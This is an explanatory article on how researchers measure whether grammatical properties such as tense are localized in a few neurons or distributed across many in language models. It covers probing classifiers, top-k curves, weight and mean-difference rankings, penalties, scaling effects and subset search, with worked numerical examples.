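# Measuring how localized or distributed a linguistic property is across neurons

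## What localized and distributed mean for neurons

A neural language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers. Those numbers carry grammatical information. For example, a simple classifier can usually tell from the list for "walked" that the verb is in the past tense. Researchers call a property such as tense *localized* if a few of the numbers carry it, and *distributed* if it is spread over many. Which term applies depends heavily on what "carry" means and on how researchers choose the few numbers.

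*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component of a network. BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that much of this literature examines, produces a vector of 768 numbers, called the hidden vector, at every layer for each word or piece of a word. By this definition, each layer therefore has 768 neurons. Some researchers instead count the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, which can change the results. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular word.

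### Predicting tense from activations

Take a corpus in which annotators have marked every English verb as past or present. Tense is then the linguistic property, meaning a labelled feature of a word or sentence. To check whether a model's activations contain it, researchers train a probe: a small classifier that receives the activations and predicts the label. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe the usual recipe. One trains the model on its own task, freezes its weights, runs it over the annotated corpus, records the activations and fits a second classifier to them. For tense the probe might be a logistic regression,

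$$p(\text{present} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector, $w$ holds one weight per neuron, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. If the probe then does well on verbs outside its training data, the activations contain information about tense.

That leaves open where in the vector the information sits. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, approached this with a procedure that, in outline, is now standard:

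1. Run the model over labelled text and record every neuron's activation on every word.
2. Rank the neurons by their estimated relevance to the property. (Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a trained probe; there are other ways.)
3. Keep the top $k$ neurons and drop the rest.
4. Train a new probe on those $k$ alone and measure how well it predicts the property on held-out words.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$, and plot performance against $k$.

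A property looks localized if its top-k curve rises sharply and flattens after a handful of neurons, and distributed if the curve climbs slowly. For English tense, the curve starts steeply. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) found two neurons in the final layer of multilingual BERT that largely separate past from present. When one is plotted against the other, most past-tense verbs land in a different region from most present-tense ones. Averaged over all the properties and languages tested, though, the curve kept rising well beyond two neurons.

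At step 4, instead of training a new probe, one can keep the old one and mask the dropped neurons by setting their activations to zero. Dalvi and colleagues tried both on the encoder of a translation system, the part that processes the source sentence. With all neurons, their probe for English parts of speech scored 93.5%. With only the top-ranked tenth, the old probe scored 69.8% and a retrained one 89.1%. With only the bottom-ranked tenth, the old probe scored 15.8% and a retrained one 80.6%. The old probe's weights suited the full set of neurons and worked badly without it, so masking made the low-ranked neurons look almost empty when they still held a good deal of usable information. Some of that information may just be the identity of the word, since giving each word its most frequent tag already scores 91.6% on this data.

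A curve also has to be compared with a baseline. In Latin, the probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label also averages 65%. A second comparison is the random baseline, which is the performance of a probe trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. If ten random neurons do nearly as well as the top ten, there is little special about the top ten.

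### Four claims under one word

Suppose someone reports that tense is localized in a small set of neurons $C$. Write $D$ for the set of all the neurons, and $A(S)$ for the held-out accuracy of a probe retrained on the set $S$. The report could mean any of these:

- $C$ is *sufficient*. The accuracy $A(C)$ comes within some small tolerance of $A(D)$.
- $C$ is *necessary*. Take $C$ away, retrain on everything else, and the accuracy $A(D \setminus C)$ falls well below $A(D)$.
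- $C$ is *exclusive* to tense. Its neurons serve that property and no other.
- $C$ is what the model *uses*. When the model goes on to choose a verb form, say, it draws on the tense information in $C$ and not on tense information elsewhere.

A top-k curve is direct evidence only for sufficiency. People nevertheless infer the other three from it, perhaps because all four occur together in everyday storage. If a file is in one drawer, it is not in the others, and anybody who needs it opens that drawer.

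A neuron that predicts one property well can easily respond to others too. English marks the third person singular and the present tense with the same ending, so a neuron that tracks the "-s" on "recognizes" helps predict both. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar neuron in an English–Arabic translation system. It was positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and "held". Its negative response to the irregular "held" suggests that it responded to more than spelling, but it was also weakly positive on plural nouns such as "videos" and "punishments". Dalvi and colleagues also found some neurons common to all forms of adjectives and others specific to comparatives or superlatives. Such sharing may be unavoidable if a model represents more features than it has neurons, an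 idea known as superposition.

Unlike the other claims, the claim about use concerns the model's own computation, which doesn't involve a probe. Belinkov and Glass describe a study of translation systems in which a classifier predicted tense from the encoder's vectors about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. The study's interpretation was that some of the information got lost on the way to the output. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap is only suggestive, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Determining whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which one changes the neurons while the model runs and observes the output.

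### One hundred copies of one neuron

Sufficiency and necessity are the easiest pair to confuse, and an artificial example shows how they differ. Suppose a hidden vector has 768 neurons. On each word, 100 of them all take the same value, and the sign of that value matches the verb's tense 95% of the time. The other 668 are noise. Past and present verbs are equally common, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

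A probe trained on any single copy scores 95%, and so does a probe trained on all 768 neurons, given enough data to learn to ignore the noise. The top-k curve reaches its ceiling at $k = 1$ and stays there, so by the test of sufficiency the property is as localized as it could be.

If we delete the copy that the ranking put first, ninety-nine remain, and a retrained probe still scores 95%. The same is true if we delete any other group of copies short of the full hundred. Any one of the hundred neurons is therefore sufficient, but none is necessary. This is redundancy, which means that the same information is available from several different neurons or sets of neurons. By the test of necessity, tense in this vector is spread over a hundred neurons, 13% of the total.

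The random baseline shows this, but the top-k curve does not. One randomly chosen neuron is a copy only 13% of the time, but ten include at least one copy about 75% of the time, and twenty about 94%. A probe on twenty random neurons therefore averages roughly 92% accuracy, close to the ceiling. The ranking has a large advantage over random selection at $k = 1$ and almost none at $k = 20$, even though the vector is the same.

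The example can also show how sufficiency differs from use. Suppose that the next layer has a nonzero weight on copy 37 and zero weights on the other ninety-nine. The model then uses only copy 37 for tense, and changing any of the others would not change the output. No probe could identify copy 37, because all the copies have identical recorded activations, and a ranking that broke the tie at random would put it first one time in a hundred.

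A neuron can also be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose one neuron carries the tense signal plus a lot of noise, and a second carries exactly the same noise and no signal. Each is nearly useless alone for predicting tense, but a linear probe can recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second from the first. If the other neurons carry no information about tense, removing either of these two ruins the prediction. A method that scores neurons one at a time would miss the pair.

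Real networks contain no exact copies, but they come close enough for the distinction to matter. The best-known case involves sentiment, which is not a grammatical property but is measured the same way. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on Amazon product reviews. A threshold on a single unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford et al. inferred that the unit held almost all of the sentiment information that the model retained. But one unit can be enough to classify reviews accurately even when other units hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) showed this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Removing the unit barely affected a classifier's accuracy and sometimes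 improved it, and 100 random neurons did better than the sentiment unit alone. The unit is still remarkable as a compact summary, since that comparison set 100 neurons against one, but other neurons also held sentiment information.

Some redundancy comes from training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, which penalizes any solution that depends on one of them. Sajjad and colleagues describe a comparison in which word vectors trained without dropout had specialized neurons for word frequency, while dropout made the same information more redundant. They also cite an analysis of pretrained language models that classed 85% of the neurons across the network as redundant.

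The same ambiguity appears in work on newer models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families hold information about grammaticality in a few neurons or in many. They defined neurons as the hidden-state coordinates of all layers, taken at the last token of the sentence. Probes on about ten selected neurons, 0.01% of the total, worked well. Probes on equally small random sets did worse but still clearly picked up some of the signal. The paper accordingly describes the signal as distributed across most layers and also potentially localizable to a handful of neurons. These descriptions are compatible if the first means that the selected neurons are not necessary and the second means that they are sufficient. Ten random neurons out of roughly 100,000 will almost never include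 any of the selected ones, so some of the information must be available elsewhere. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a method that uses feed-forward neurons to detect factual errors in model output, gave similar results for a property outside linguistics. Selection helped most when the probe used very few neurons, and random sets of a few hundred recovered much of the signal.

### Where the question came from

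Belinkov and Glass trace this kind of analysis to the 1980s, when Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned the English past tense and examined a version with eight inputs and eight outputs, small enough to describe completely. Interest in single neurons grew after *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) examined networks trained to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. One memory cell tracked line length, starting high and decaying until the next newline. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for as long as 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. These cells were found by looking for interpretable ones, and such a search cannot establish how much of what a network represents is held in single interpretable cells.

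Much of the vocabulary comes from neuroscience, which contrasts focal and distributed codes. Neuroscience also gives reason for caution, because a classifier can decode a property from activity that the brain may not use to identify it. In *Focal versus distributed temporal cortex activity for speech sound category assignment*, Bouton, Chambon and colleagues (2018) recorded brain activity while people identified syllables such as "ba" and "da". A classifier could tell the syllables apart from activity in many parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, including places with little or no measurable response to the sounds. Yet the identification itself seemed to rely on one small region of the temporal lobe, and a patient with a lesion there could not do the task. The researchers add that a classifier could presumably identify speech sounds from the nerve signals leaving the ear, but nobody would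 conclude that the brain had recognized them at that stage.

Different practical goals require different claims about neurons. Making a system smaller or faster requires only that the remaining neurons be sufficient, so it doesn't matter whether the discarded ones held the same information. Sajjad and colleagues report a case in which fewer than 10% of a model's neurons, used as input features for several tasks, preserved more than 97% of the performance. Controlling a model requires neurons that the model uses. Bau and colleagues, for example, had some success switching a translation from past to present by altering a single neuron. Preferably, such neurons are exclusive to tense, so that the rest of the sentence stays intact. Removing information altogether, for instance about gender, is a question of necessity, and in the vector with a hundred copies it requires finding all hundred.

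## Ranking neurons by classifier weights or class averages

A top-k curve depends on the order in which neurons enter the probe. Researchers usually either train a probe on all the neurons and rank the neurons by their weights, or compare each neuron's average activation between labels without training a probe. The two methods can give the same neuron completely different ranks, and changing the units of an activation can reorder either list.

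### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The standard way to rank neurons by weight is Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which Dalvi and colleagues introduced in their work on translation systems. It trains a logistic regression on all the neurons and uses the size of each neuron's weight as its importance. Despite its name, the method does not use correlation coefficients.

With $D$ neurons and $L$ labels, the probe has $D \times L$ weights, which form one vector $\theta_l$ for each label $l$. For a word with hidden vector $h$, the probability of label $l$ is

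$$P_\theta(l \mid h) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot h)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot h)}.$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the training words. The first term is small when the probe predicts the labels well. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant $\lambda_1$. The third is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights times $\lambda_2$. Statisticians call the L1 penalty alone the lasso, the L2 penalty alone ridge, and the combination the elastic net.

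The penalties guard against overfitting and also help determine each label's weights. Adding the same vector to every $\theta_l$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so without a penalty the data do not determine the weights of any individual label. When $\lambda_2$ is above zero, exactly one set of weights is best.

For a single label, the ranking sorts the neurons by $|\theta_{l,j}|$, the absolute weight of neuron $j$. The sign doesn't matter, since a large negative weight is strong evidence against the label. To rank neurons for a whole set of labels, such as all parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues merge the per-label lists:

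1. Choose a small percentage $p$.
2. For each label, take the neurons with the largest weights until together they hold $p$ percent of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Append to the overall ranking every neuron from step 2 that is not yet in it.
4. Raise $p$ and repeat until it reaches 100.

Suppose five neurons are ranked using two labels. For nouns, neurons 1 to 5 hold 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent of the weight. For interjections, neuron 5 holds 80 percent and the others hold 5 percent each. At $p = 25$, nouns add neuron 1 and interjections add neuron 5. Nouns then add neuron 2 at $p = 50$ and neuron 3 at $p = 75$. Interjections add nothing at either step because neuron 5 alone holds more than $p$ percent of their weight, so neuron 4 ranks last.

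In this example the label with concentrated weights takes up few places near the top. But *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reports that in practice the algorithm gave every label the same number of neurons at each stage. If one label had ten important neurons and another had two, each would get five of the first ten places, and three unimportant neurons would outrank five important ones. This equal split does not obviously follow from the published steps, so the cause may lie in the implementation. Antverg and Belinkov instead score each neuron by its mean absolute weight over all labels, which worked better in early experiments. However, averaging lowers the scores of neurons that matter for only a few labels. With 44 part-of-speech tags, a neuron that matters only for interjections keeps a forty-fourth of its interjection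 weight. Two papers that both rank neurons by "the weights of a linear probe" may therefore produce different lists from the same probe.

Ranking neurons by classifier weights is attractive because it takes little computation. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, point out that searching through subsets becomes infeasible with thousands of neurons, whereas one trained probe yields a ranking for every label at once. The individual neurons that Dalvi and colleagues display also look sensible. For example, the ten words that most activate one neuron in their English–French system are nine names of months and "presidential".

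### What the penalties do to correlated neurons

The L1 and L2 penalties treat redundant neurons differently. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their probe weights must add up to 2. If one neuron has all the weight, the sum of absolute weights is 2 and the sum of squares is 4. If each has a weight of 1, the sum of absolute weights is still 2, but the sum of squares is only 2. Ridge, which uses the L2 penalty, therefore splits the weight equally. The lasso, which uses the L1 penalty, doesn't favor either arrangement. When the activations differ slightly, it tends to put most of the weight on whichever neuron happens to do better in the training sample.

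In the earlier example of a vector with a hundred copies of one tense neuron, ridge would give each copy a hundredth of the total weight. Another neuron with weak but unique information about tense might get a twentieth of that total and outrank all hundred copies, although any one copy predicts tense with 95% accuracy. The lasso could rank one copy at the top and give the other ninety-nine zero weight, the same as uninformative neurons, which would make tense appear to be encoded in a single neuron.

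*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues) traces lasso ranking to Radford and colleagues' work on sentiment, and ridge ranking to a study by Lakretz and colleagues. Lasso ranking suits a search for a few specialized neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net because they expected networks to contain both focused neurons and groups of neurons that work together. The L1 penalty removes useless neurons, and the L2 penalty keeps correlated ones together. If neurons are exact copies of each other, any $\lambda_2$ above zero splits the classifier weight equally among them. For the imperfect copies in real networks, the split depends on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so the penalties influence how localized a property appears.

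Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found a large effect for a property outside linguistics. They trained lasso probes to distinguish AI-written from human-written text, using 9,216 hidden-state coordinates from BERT's twelve layers. For text by GPT-4, their weakest penalty left an average of 283 neurons with nonzero weights, and a penalty fifty times as strong left 18. The amount of data also matters, because the loss adds up over the training examples and the penalty does not. At their final penalty strength, 7,500 texts produced about 80 neurons, 1,000 texts produced 9, and 500 texts produced none. The number of nonzero weights is therefore a poor measure of localization unless the penalty and the sample size are the same.

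### Choosing the penalties

Dalvi and colleagues chose the strengths of their L1 and L2 penalties, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, by hand. They trained probes for English parts of speech using a grid of values from 0 to 1 for each, looking for a setting that selected both individual neurons and groups of neurons without losing much accuracy. Accuracy was much more sensitive to the L1 penalty. With $\lambda_1 = 0.001$ and no L2 penalty, it fell from 94.01% to 82.80%, while $\lambda_2 = 0.001$ with no L1 penalty left it at 93.71%. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%, and used those values in all their experiments.

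Accuracy alone could not have determined the choice, because every combination on the grid from zero to 0.00001 scored between 93.40% and 94.01%. Probes with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different weights.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, called the manual choice "cumbersome and error-prone" and automated it. For each pair of penalties they trained a probe, ranked the neurons and calculated

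$$S = \alpha G - \beta C.$$

Here $G$ is the probe's accuracy when only the top 20% of neurons keep their activations and the rest are set to zero, minus its accuracy when only the bottom 20% keep theirs. $C$ is the accuracy lost to the penalties, compared with an unpenalized probe on all neurons. The best pair gives a large $G$ and a small $C$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, as in their experiments, a gap five points wider makes up for a five-point loss of accuracy. For parts of speech in BERT, the probe scored 90.16% with the top 20% of neurons and 16.86% with the bottom 20%.

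This score is biased toward sparse weights. Suppose all 768 neurons were copies of one tense signal, each 95% accurate. With equal weights, the top and bottom fifths would predict tense equally well, and the first term of the score would be zero. With all the weight on one copy, the top fifth would score 95% and the bottom fifth 50%, and the first term would be 22.5 points. The search would choose the second solution even though tense is spread evenly across all the neurons. The bias comes from masking neurons without retraining the probe. The 2023 paper by Durrani and colleagues also describes the step as masking, but its pseudo-code trains a new probe on each masked set. With that retraining, both solutions would score the same.

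The automated search selected different penalties for different tasks. In BERT, $\lambda_1$ was 0.001 for parts of speech and 0.00001 for CCG supertagging, in which each word's label encodes its syntactic role. So when Durrani and colleagues compare how many neurons the two tasks need, the rankings come from probes whose L1 penalties differ by a factor of 100. Using the same penalties for every task avoids that problem, but the choice of values is no less arbitrary. Fan and colleagues used 0.01 for both constants throughout, a thousand times the value that Dalvi and colleagues had chosen for their older models.

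### Comparing class averages

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that needs no probe, which they called Probeless. For each label $l$, one averages the hidden vectors of all the words with that label, which gives a mean vector $q(l)$. The score of neuron $j$ is the sum of the absolute differences between its averages, over all pairs of labels:

$$r_j = \sum_{l, l'} |q_j(l) - q_j(l')|.$$

The mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by $r_j$ from high to low. For tense with two labels, $r_j$ is proportional to the gap between the neuron's averages on past and present verbs. The method requires no training and no choice of penalty. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for experiments that have to be very fast. That paper studies feed-forward units, measured after the nonlinearity, rather than hidden-state coordinates.

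With more than two labels, the sum can hide differences between neurons. Suppose one neuron averages 0 on masculine nouns, 0 on feminine nouns and 3 on neuter nouns, and another averages 0, 1.5 and 3. Only the second neuron's averages separate masculine from feminine nouns, but both neurons score 6 if each pair of labels is counted once. With three labels, the score is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, wherever the middle one lies. The formula also gives rare and common labels equal influence, whereas a probe's loss counts each word once, so common labels dominate it.

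Fan and colleagues use a variant with the same name. They compare one label with a random sample of all other words and score each neuron by the first average minus the second, without taking the absolute value. Taken literally, this formula ranks a neuron at the bottom if it responds to a property with strongly negative values. For example, Bau and colleagues found a translation neuron that is positive on "recognizes" and negative on "published". It would rank near the top for third-person singular present verbs but near the bottom for past-tense verbs. With the absolute value, it would rank high for both.

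### Other scores for single neurons

Class averages are one of several statistics that researchers calculate for each neuron separately. Another is intersection over union, which Fan and colleagues take from work by Mu and Andreas. Researchers pick an activation threshold and mark the words on which the neuron exceeds it. They then divide the number of marked words that have the label by the number of words that are marked, have the label, or both. If 100 words in a corpus are past-tense verbs and a neuron exceeds its threshold on 120 words, 80 of them past-tense verbs, the score is 80/140, or 0.57.

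The threshold is usually a percentile of the neuron's activations, so the score depends on how common the label is. If only 10 words exceed the threshold, even a perfect neuron cannot score more than 10/100 on a label with 100 words. The score also ignores any response below the threshold, so a neuron that marks past tense with large negative values scores zero.

Mutual information, which Gurnee and colleagues list among the established scoring rules, measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

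$$I(a; l) = \sum_{a, l} p(a, l) \log \frac{p(a, l)}{p(a)\, p(l)},$$

where $a$ is the activation, sorted into bins. It can detect patterns that averages miss. Imagine a neuron that stays near 0 on present verbs and takes values near $-2$ on half of the past verbs and near $+2$ on the other half. Its two averages are equal, so its mean difference is zero. Yet its activation reveals the tense perfectly, and for equally common tenses its mutual information is at the maximum of one bit. A linear probe could not use this neuron by itself either. A mutual-information ranking may thus put neurons near the top that a linear probe then fails to exploit.

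A neuron's area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen word with the label activates it more than a randomly chosen word without the label. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and values near 0 are as informative as values near 1. Blicharz and Grunwald tried AUC as an alternative to the lasso, keeping every neuron with an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 that also passed a strict significance test. For four of their six text generators, this rule kept between 238 and 784 neurons, compared with 58 to 74 for the lasso, and few neurons were in both sets. One would expect redundancy to produce much of that difference, because a neuron that duplicates another has the same AUC and passes the same threshold, while the lasso tends to discard it. For text by Cohere's model, however, the AUC rule kept fewer neurons than the lasso.

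Recent work on multilingual models scores neurons individually to find those that respond to a particular language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) applies a method that counts how often each feed-forward neuron activates in each language, rescales those frequencies to add up to one, and calculates their entropy. Low entropy means that the activity falls mostly in one or two languages. The rescaling discards the overall level of activity, so a neuron that fires on one French word in ten thousand and never in another language has zero entropy. The method therefore first removes neurons that rarely activate in any language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B by overlap coefficients, which measure how much a neuron's activations in two languages overlap. These scores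 can reflect differences in spread as well as in average.

### A large weight on a neuron with no signal

Unlike all these one-neuron scores, a weight ranking takes the other neurons into account. In a less extreme version of the earlier example with shared noise, neurons A and B are measured on a corpus where past and present verbs are equally common. Within each tense, both activations are normally distributed with variance 1. A's average is higher by 1 on present verbs than on past verbs. B's average is the same for both tenses, so B alone carries no information about tense. But within each tense, the two activations have a correlation of 0.9, so when A is unusually high for the verb's tense, B usually is too.

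For normal distributions like these, the best linear weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and $\delta$ the vector of mean differences. Here,

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 \\ -4.74 \end{pmatrix}.$$

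The weights on A and B are in the proportion 1 to $-0.9$, because subtracting B cancels much of A's noise. The average of $A - 0.9B$ still differs by 1 between the tenses, but the variance of its noise is only $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The averages for the two tenses are therefore 2.29 standard deviations apart, compared with 1 for A alone. The best threshold identifies the tense correctly about 69% of the time using A alone, 50% using B alone, and 87% using both.

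A weight ranking places B just below A, while a mean-difference ranking gives B a score of zero. Both are valid because they measure different things. The weight shows how much a linear probe relies on a neuron when it also has all the others, and the mean difference shows whether the neuron's own activation changes with tense. B is worth keeping if the goal is to predict accurately from few inputs, but not if the goal is to find neurons that represent tense, since B does not.

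Add a third neuron, C, whose averages differ by 2 and whose noise is independent of the others.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Best weight | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.26 | 69% |
| B | 0 | −4.74 | 50% |
| C | 2 | 2.00 | 84% |

The weight ranking is A, B, C, and the mean-difference ranking is C, A, B. A probe that uses only the top-ranked neuron reaches 69% with the weight ranking, which picks A, and 84% with the mean-difference ranking, which picks C. With two neurons, the probe reaches about 87% under either ranking, and with all three it reaches 94%. The weights come from a probe that uses every neuron, so they can be a poor guide for choosing only a few.

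Penalties bring the two rankings closer together. In a least-squares version of the probe for A and B, an L2 penalty of strength $\gamma$ changes the ratio of B's weight to A's from $-0.9$ to $-0.9/(1+\gamma)$, which is $-0.09$ at $\gamma = 9$. As the L2 penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the mean differences, and the same is true of logistic regression when the classes are of equal size. As one relaxes a strong L1 penalty, the neuron with the largest mean difference is the first to receive a nonzero weight. A weight ranking from a heavily penalized probe may therefore largely reproduce the mean-difference ranking.

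Neuroscientists have long faced this problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which predicted people's reaction times from measurements of infrared light passing through the head, warns that channels can receive strong weights merely because they help remove noise from other channels. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* tested for such an effect in brain scans and found that locations whose noise was more correlated with that of other locations received higher weights. The relationship was consistent across participants, but the average rank correlation was only 0.045, so noise correlation explained very little of how the locations ranked there. The size of the effect in a language model depends on how strongly its neurons' noise is correlated, so an example with a correlation of 0.9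 shows only what is possible.

The choice of ranking can also matter before any probe is trained. Gurnee and colleagues first keep the neurons with the largest mean differences, then apply more elaborate selection methods to those. This saves a lot of computation, but the first step would discard a neuron like B, so no later method could select it.

### Changing the scale of a neuron

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten does not change how much information they carry about tense. But it makes the neuron's mean difference ten times as large and its weight in an unpenalized probe a tenth as large, since the product of weight and activation has to stay the same. So if two neurons are equally informative and one varies ten times as much, the mean-difference ranking puts that neuron first and the weight ranking puts it last.

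Penalties also favor the larger neuron. It needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so its L1 penalty is a tenth as large and its L2 penalty a hundredth as large. The lasso is therefore more likely to keep it, although its weight may still be small.

*Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* describes the same problem with scalp electrodes, where channels with large voltage changes can get small weights and vice versa. Following earlier work by Haufe and colleagues, it multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example of A and B, multiplying $(5.26, -4.74)$ by the noise covariance gives $(1, 0)$, the vector of mean differences. This removes the weight that B received for cancelling noise. The result still depends on scale, because the mean differences depend on the units of each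 neuron.

Standardizing each neuron first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, removes differences in scale. Blicharz and Grunwald do this for all 9,216 of their neurons, computing both statistics from the training data only. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025), which compares neurons' responses to original and AI-written prose, gets a similar result by ranking with Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two classes. When the classes are equally large, $d$, the usual $t$-statistic and the correlation between activation and label all put the neurons in the same order. So does AUC if the activations are normally distributed with equal variances. Standardizing doesn't help with correlated noise, since A and B had equal variances from the start.

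Scale matters in transformers because some coordinates of their hidden vectors take much larger values than the rest. Blicharz and Grunwald cite two 2021 studies of unusual coordinates in BERT and related models, one of which calls them "rogue dimensions". Suppose a large-valued coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and its averages for past and present tense differ by 2, while an ordinary neuron has a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by 1.5. Ranking by raw mean difference puts the large-valued coordinate first, although it predicts tense with only 52% accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary neuron.

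A large coordinate can rank first by chance. With 200 independent examples of each tense, the standard error of its mean difference is $20\sqrt{2/200} = 2$. If the coordinate had no relation to tense, its measured difference would exceed the ordinary neuron's 1.5 about 45% of the time. A weight ranking can instead make a large, informative coordinate appear unimportant, because the coordinate needs only a small weight.

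Dalvi and colleagues describe no standardization step in their method, and Antverg and Belinkov describe none for either ranking. The omission matters more when a ranking covers several layers. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues combined all 13 layers of BERT, including the embedding layer, into one vector of 9,984 neurons and then counted how many top neurons came from each layer. If activations vary more in some layers than in others, the count partly reflects scale, because weight ranking moves neurons from the high-variance layers down and mean-difference ranking moves them up.

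Standardizing is appropriate for measuring what a probe could decode, but it can mislead about how much a neuron affects the next layer. It treats a neuron whose activation barely changes as equal to one whose activation changes a lot, provided that both separate the labels equally well. The next layer applies fixed weights to the original activations, so for a given weight, a larger change in a neuron has a larger effect.

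## Searching for the best subset of a given size

Weight rankings and mean-difference rankings score every neuron once and then keep the top $k$. One can instead search directly for the $k$ neurons that predict the property best as a group. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues state the problem this way: for every set $S$ of $k$ neurons, train a probe on $S$ alone and add up the log-probabilities that it assigns to the correct labels of held-out words. The best set has the highest total,

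$$S^\star = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = k} \ \sum_n \log p_{\theta_S}(l_n \mid h_{n,S}),$$

where $D$ is the set of all neurons, $h_{n,S}$ holds the activations of word $n$ on the neurons in $S$, $l_n$ is the word's label and $\theta_S$ are the parameters of the probe for $S$. The total is the log-likelihood of the held-out labels. Accuracy would also work as a criterion. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that any criterion based on performance would be more robust than ranking by weights, because weights depend on the correlations between neurons, their variances and the penalties.

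### Why exact search is hard

BERT's 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs, about 75 million triples and roughly $10^{79}$ sets of 50, too many to train a probe on each.

Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. A cleverer method might still avoid checking every set. The limit on the number of neurons makes the problem hard, as *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) points out for linear regression, because fitting a linear probe to a fixed set of neurons is easy. According to *Subset Selection in Sparse Matrices* (Del Pia, 2018), researchers know of few special cases of the regression problem that a fast method can always solve.

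Shortcuts can fail because the error rates of single neurons and small sets don't guarantee which larger set is best. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) considered two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, like the past and present verbs in the earlier examples. They proved that any ordering of the subsets of measurements by error rate is possible, as long as adding a measurement never raises the error. In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson proved the same for features with a finite number of values. They also showed that a search that skips even one set of size $k$ can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best set.

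Peña and Nilsson found that the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together is much easier to find than the best set of a given size. Suppose that every combination of feature values can occur and that two labels never tie for most likely. Then a feature belongs to the smallest set exactly when removing it from the full set raises the error, so one test per feature is enough. Exact copies violate the first condition. In the vector with a hundred copies of one tense neuron, the test would discard all hundred, because no single copy is necessary. The smallest set must also predict exactly as well as the full set, so it has to include even a neuron that improves accuracy by a thousandth of a point.

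### Greedy selection

Greedy selection builds the set one neuron at a time:

1. Train a probe on each neuron alone and keep the best neuron.
2. Train a probe on each pair that contains this neuron and keep the best pair.
3. Continue adding whichever neuron helps most until the set has $k$ neurons.

The order in which greedy selection adds neurons is also a ranking, and unlike a mean-difference ranking, it accounts for redundancy. If the hundred copies had the largest mean differences, they would fill the first hundred places in a mean-difference ranking. Greedy selection would add one copy and then a neuron that provides new information.

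The search still takes a lot of computation if each candidate set needs its own probe. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons takes $768 + 767 + \dots + 719 = 37{,}175$ probes for a single property, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round up to 38,400 (50 times 768). *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) reports that this kind of retraining took several hours on one graphics card for English number (singular or plural). Probes that need no retraining took minutes or seconds.

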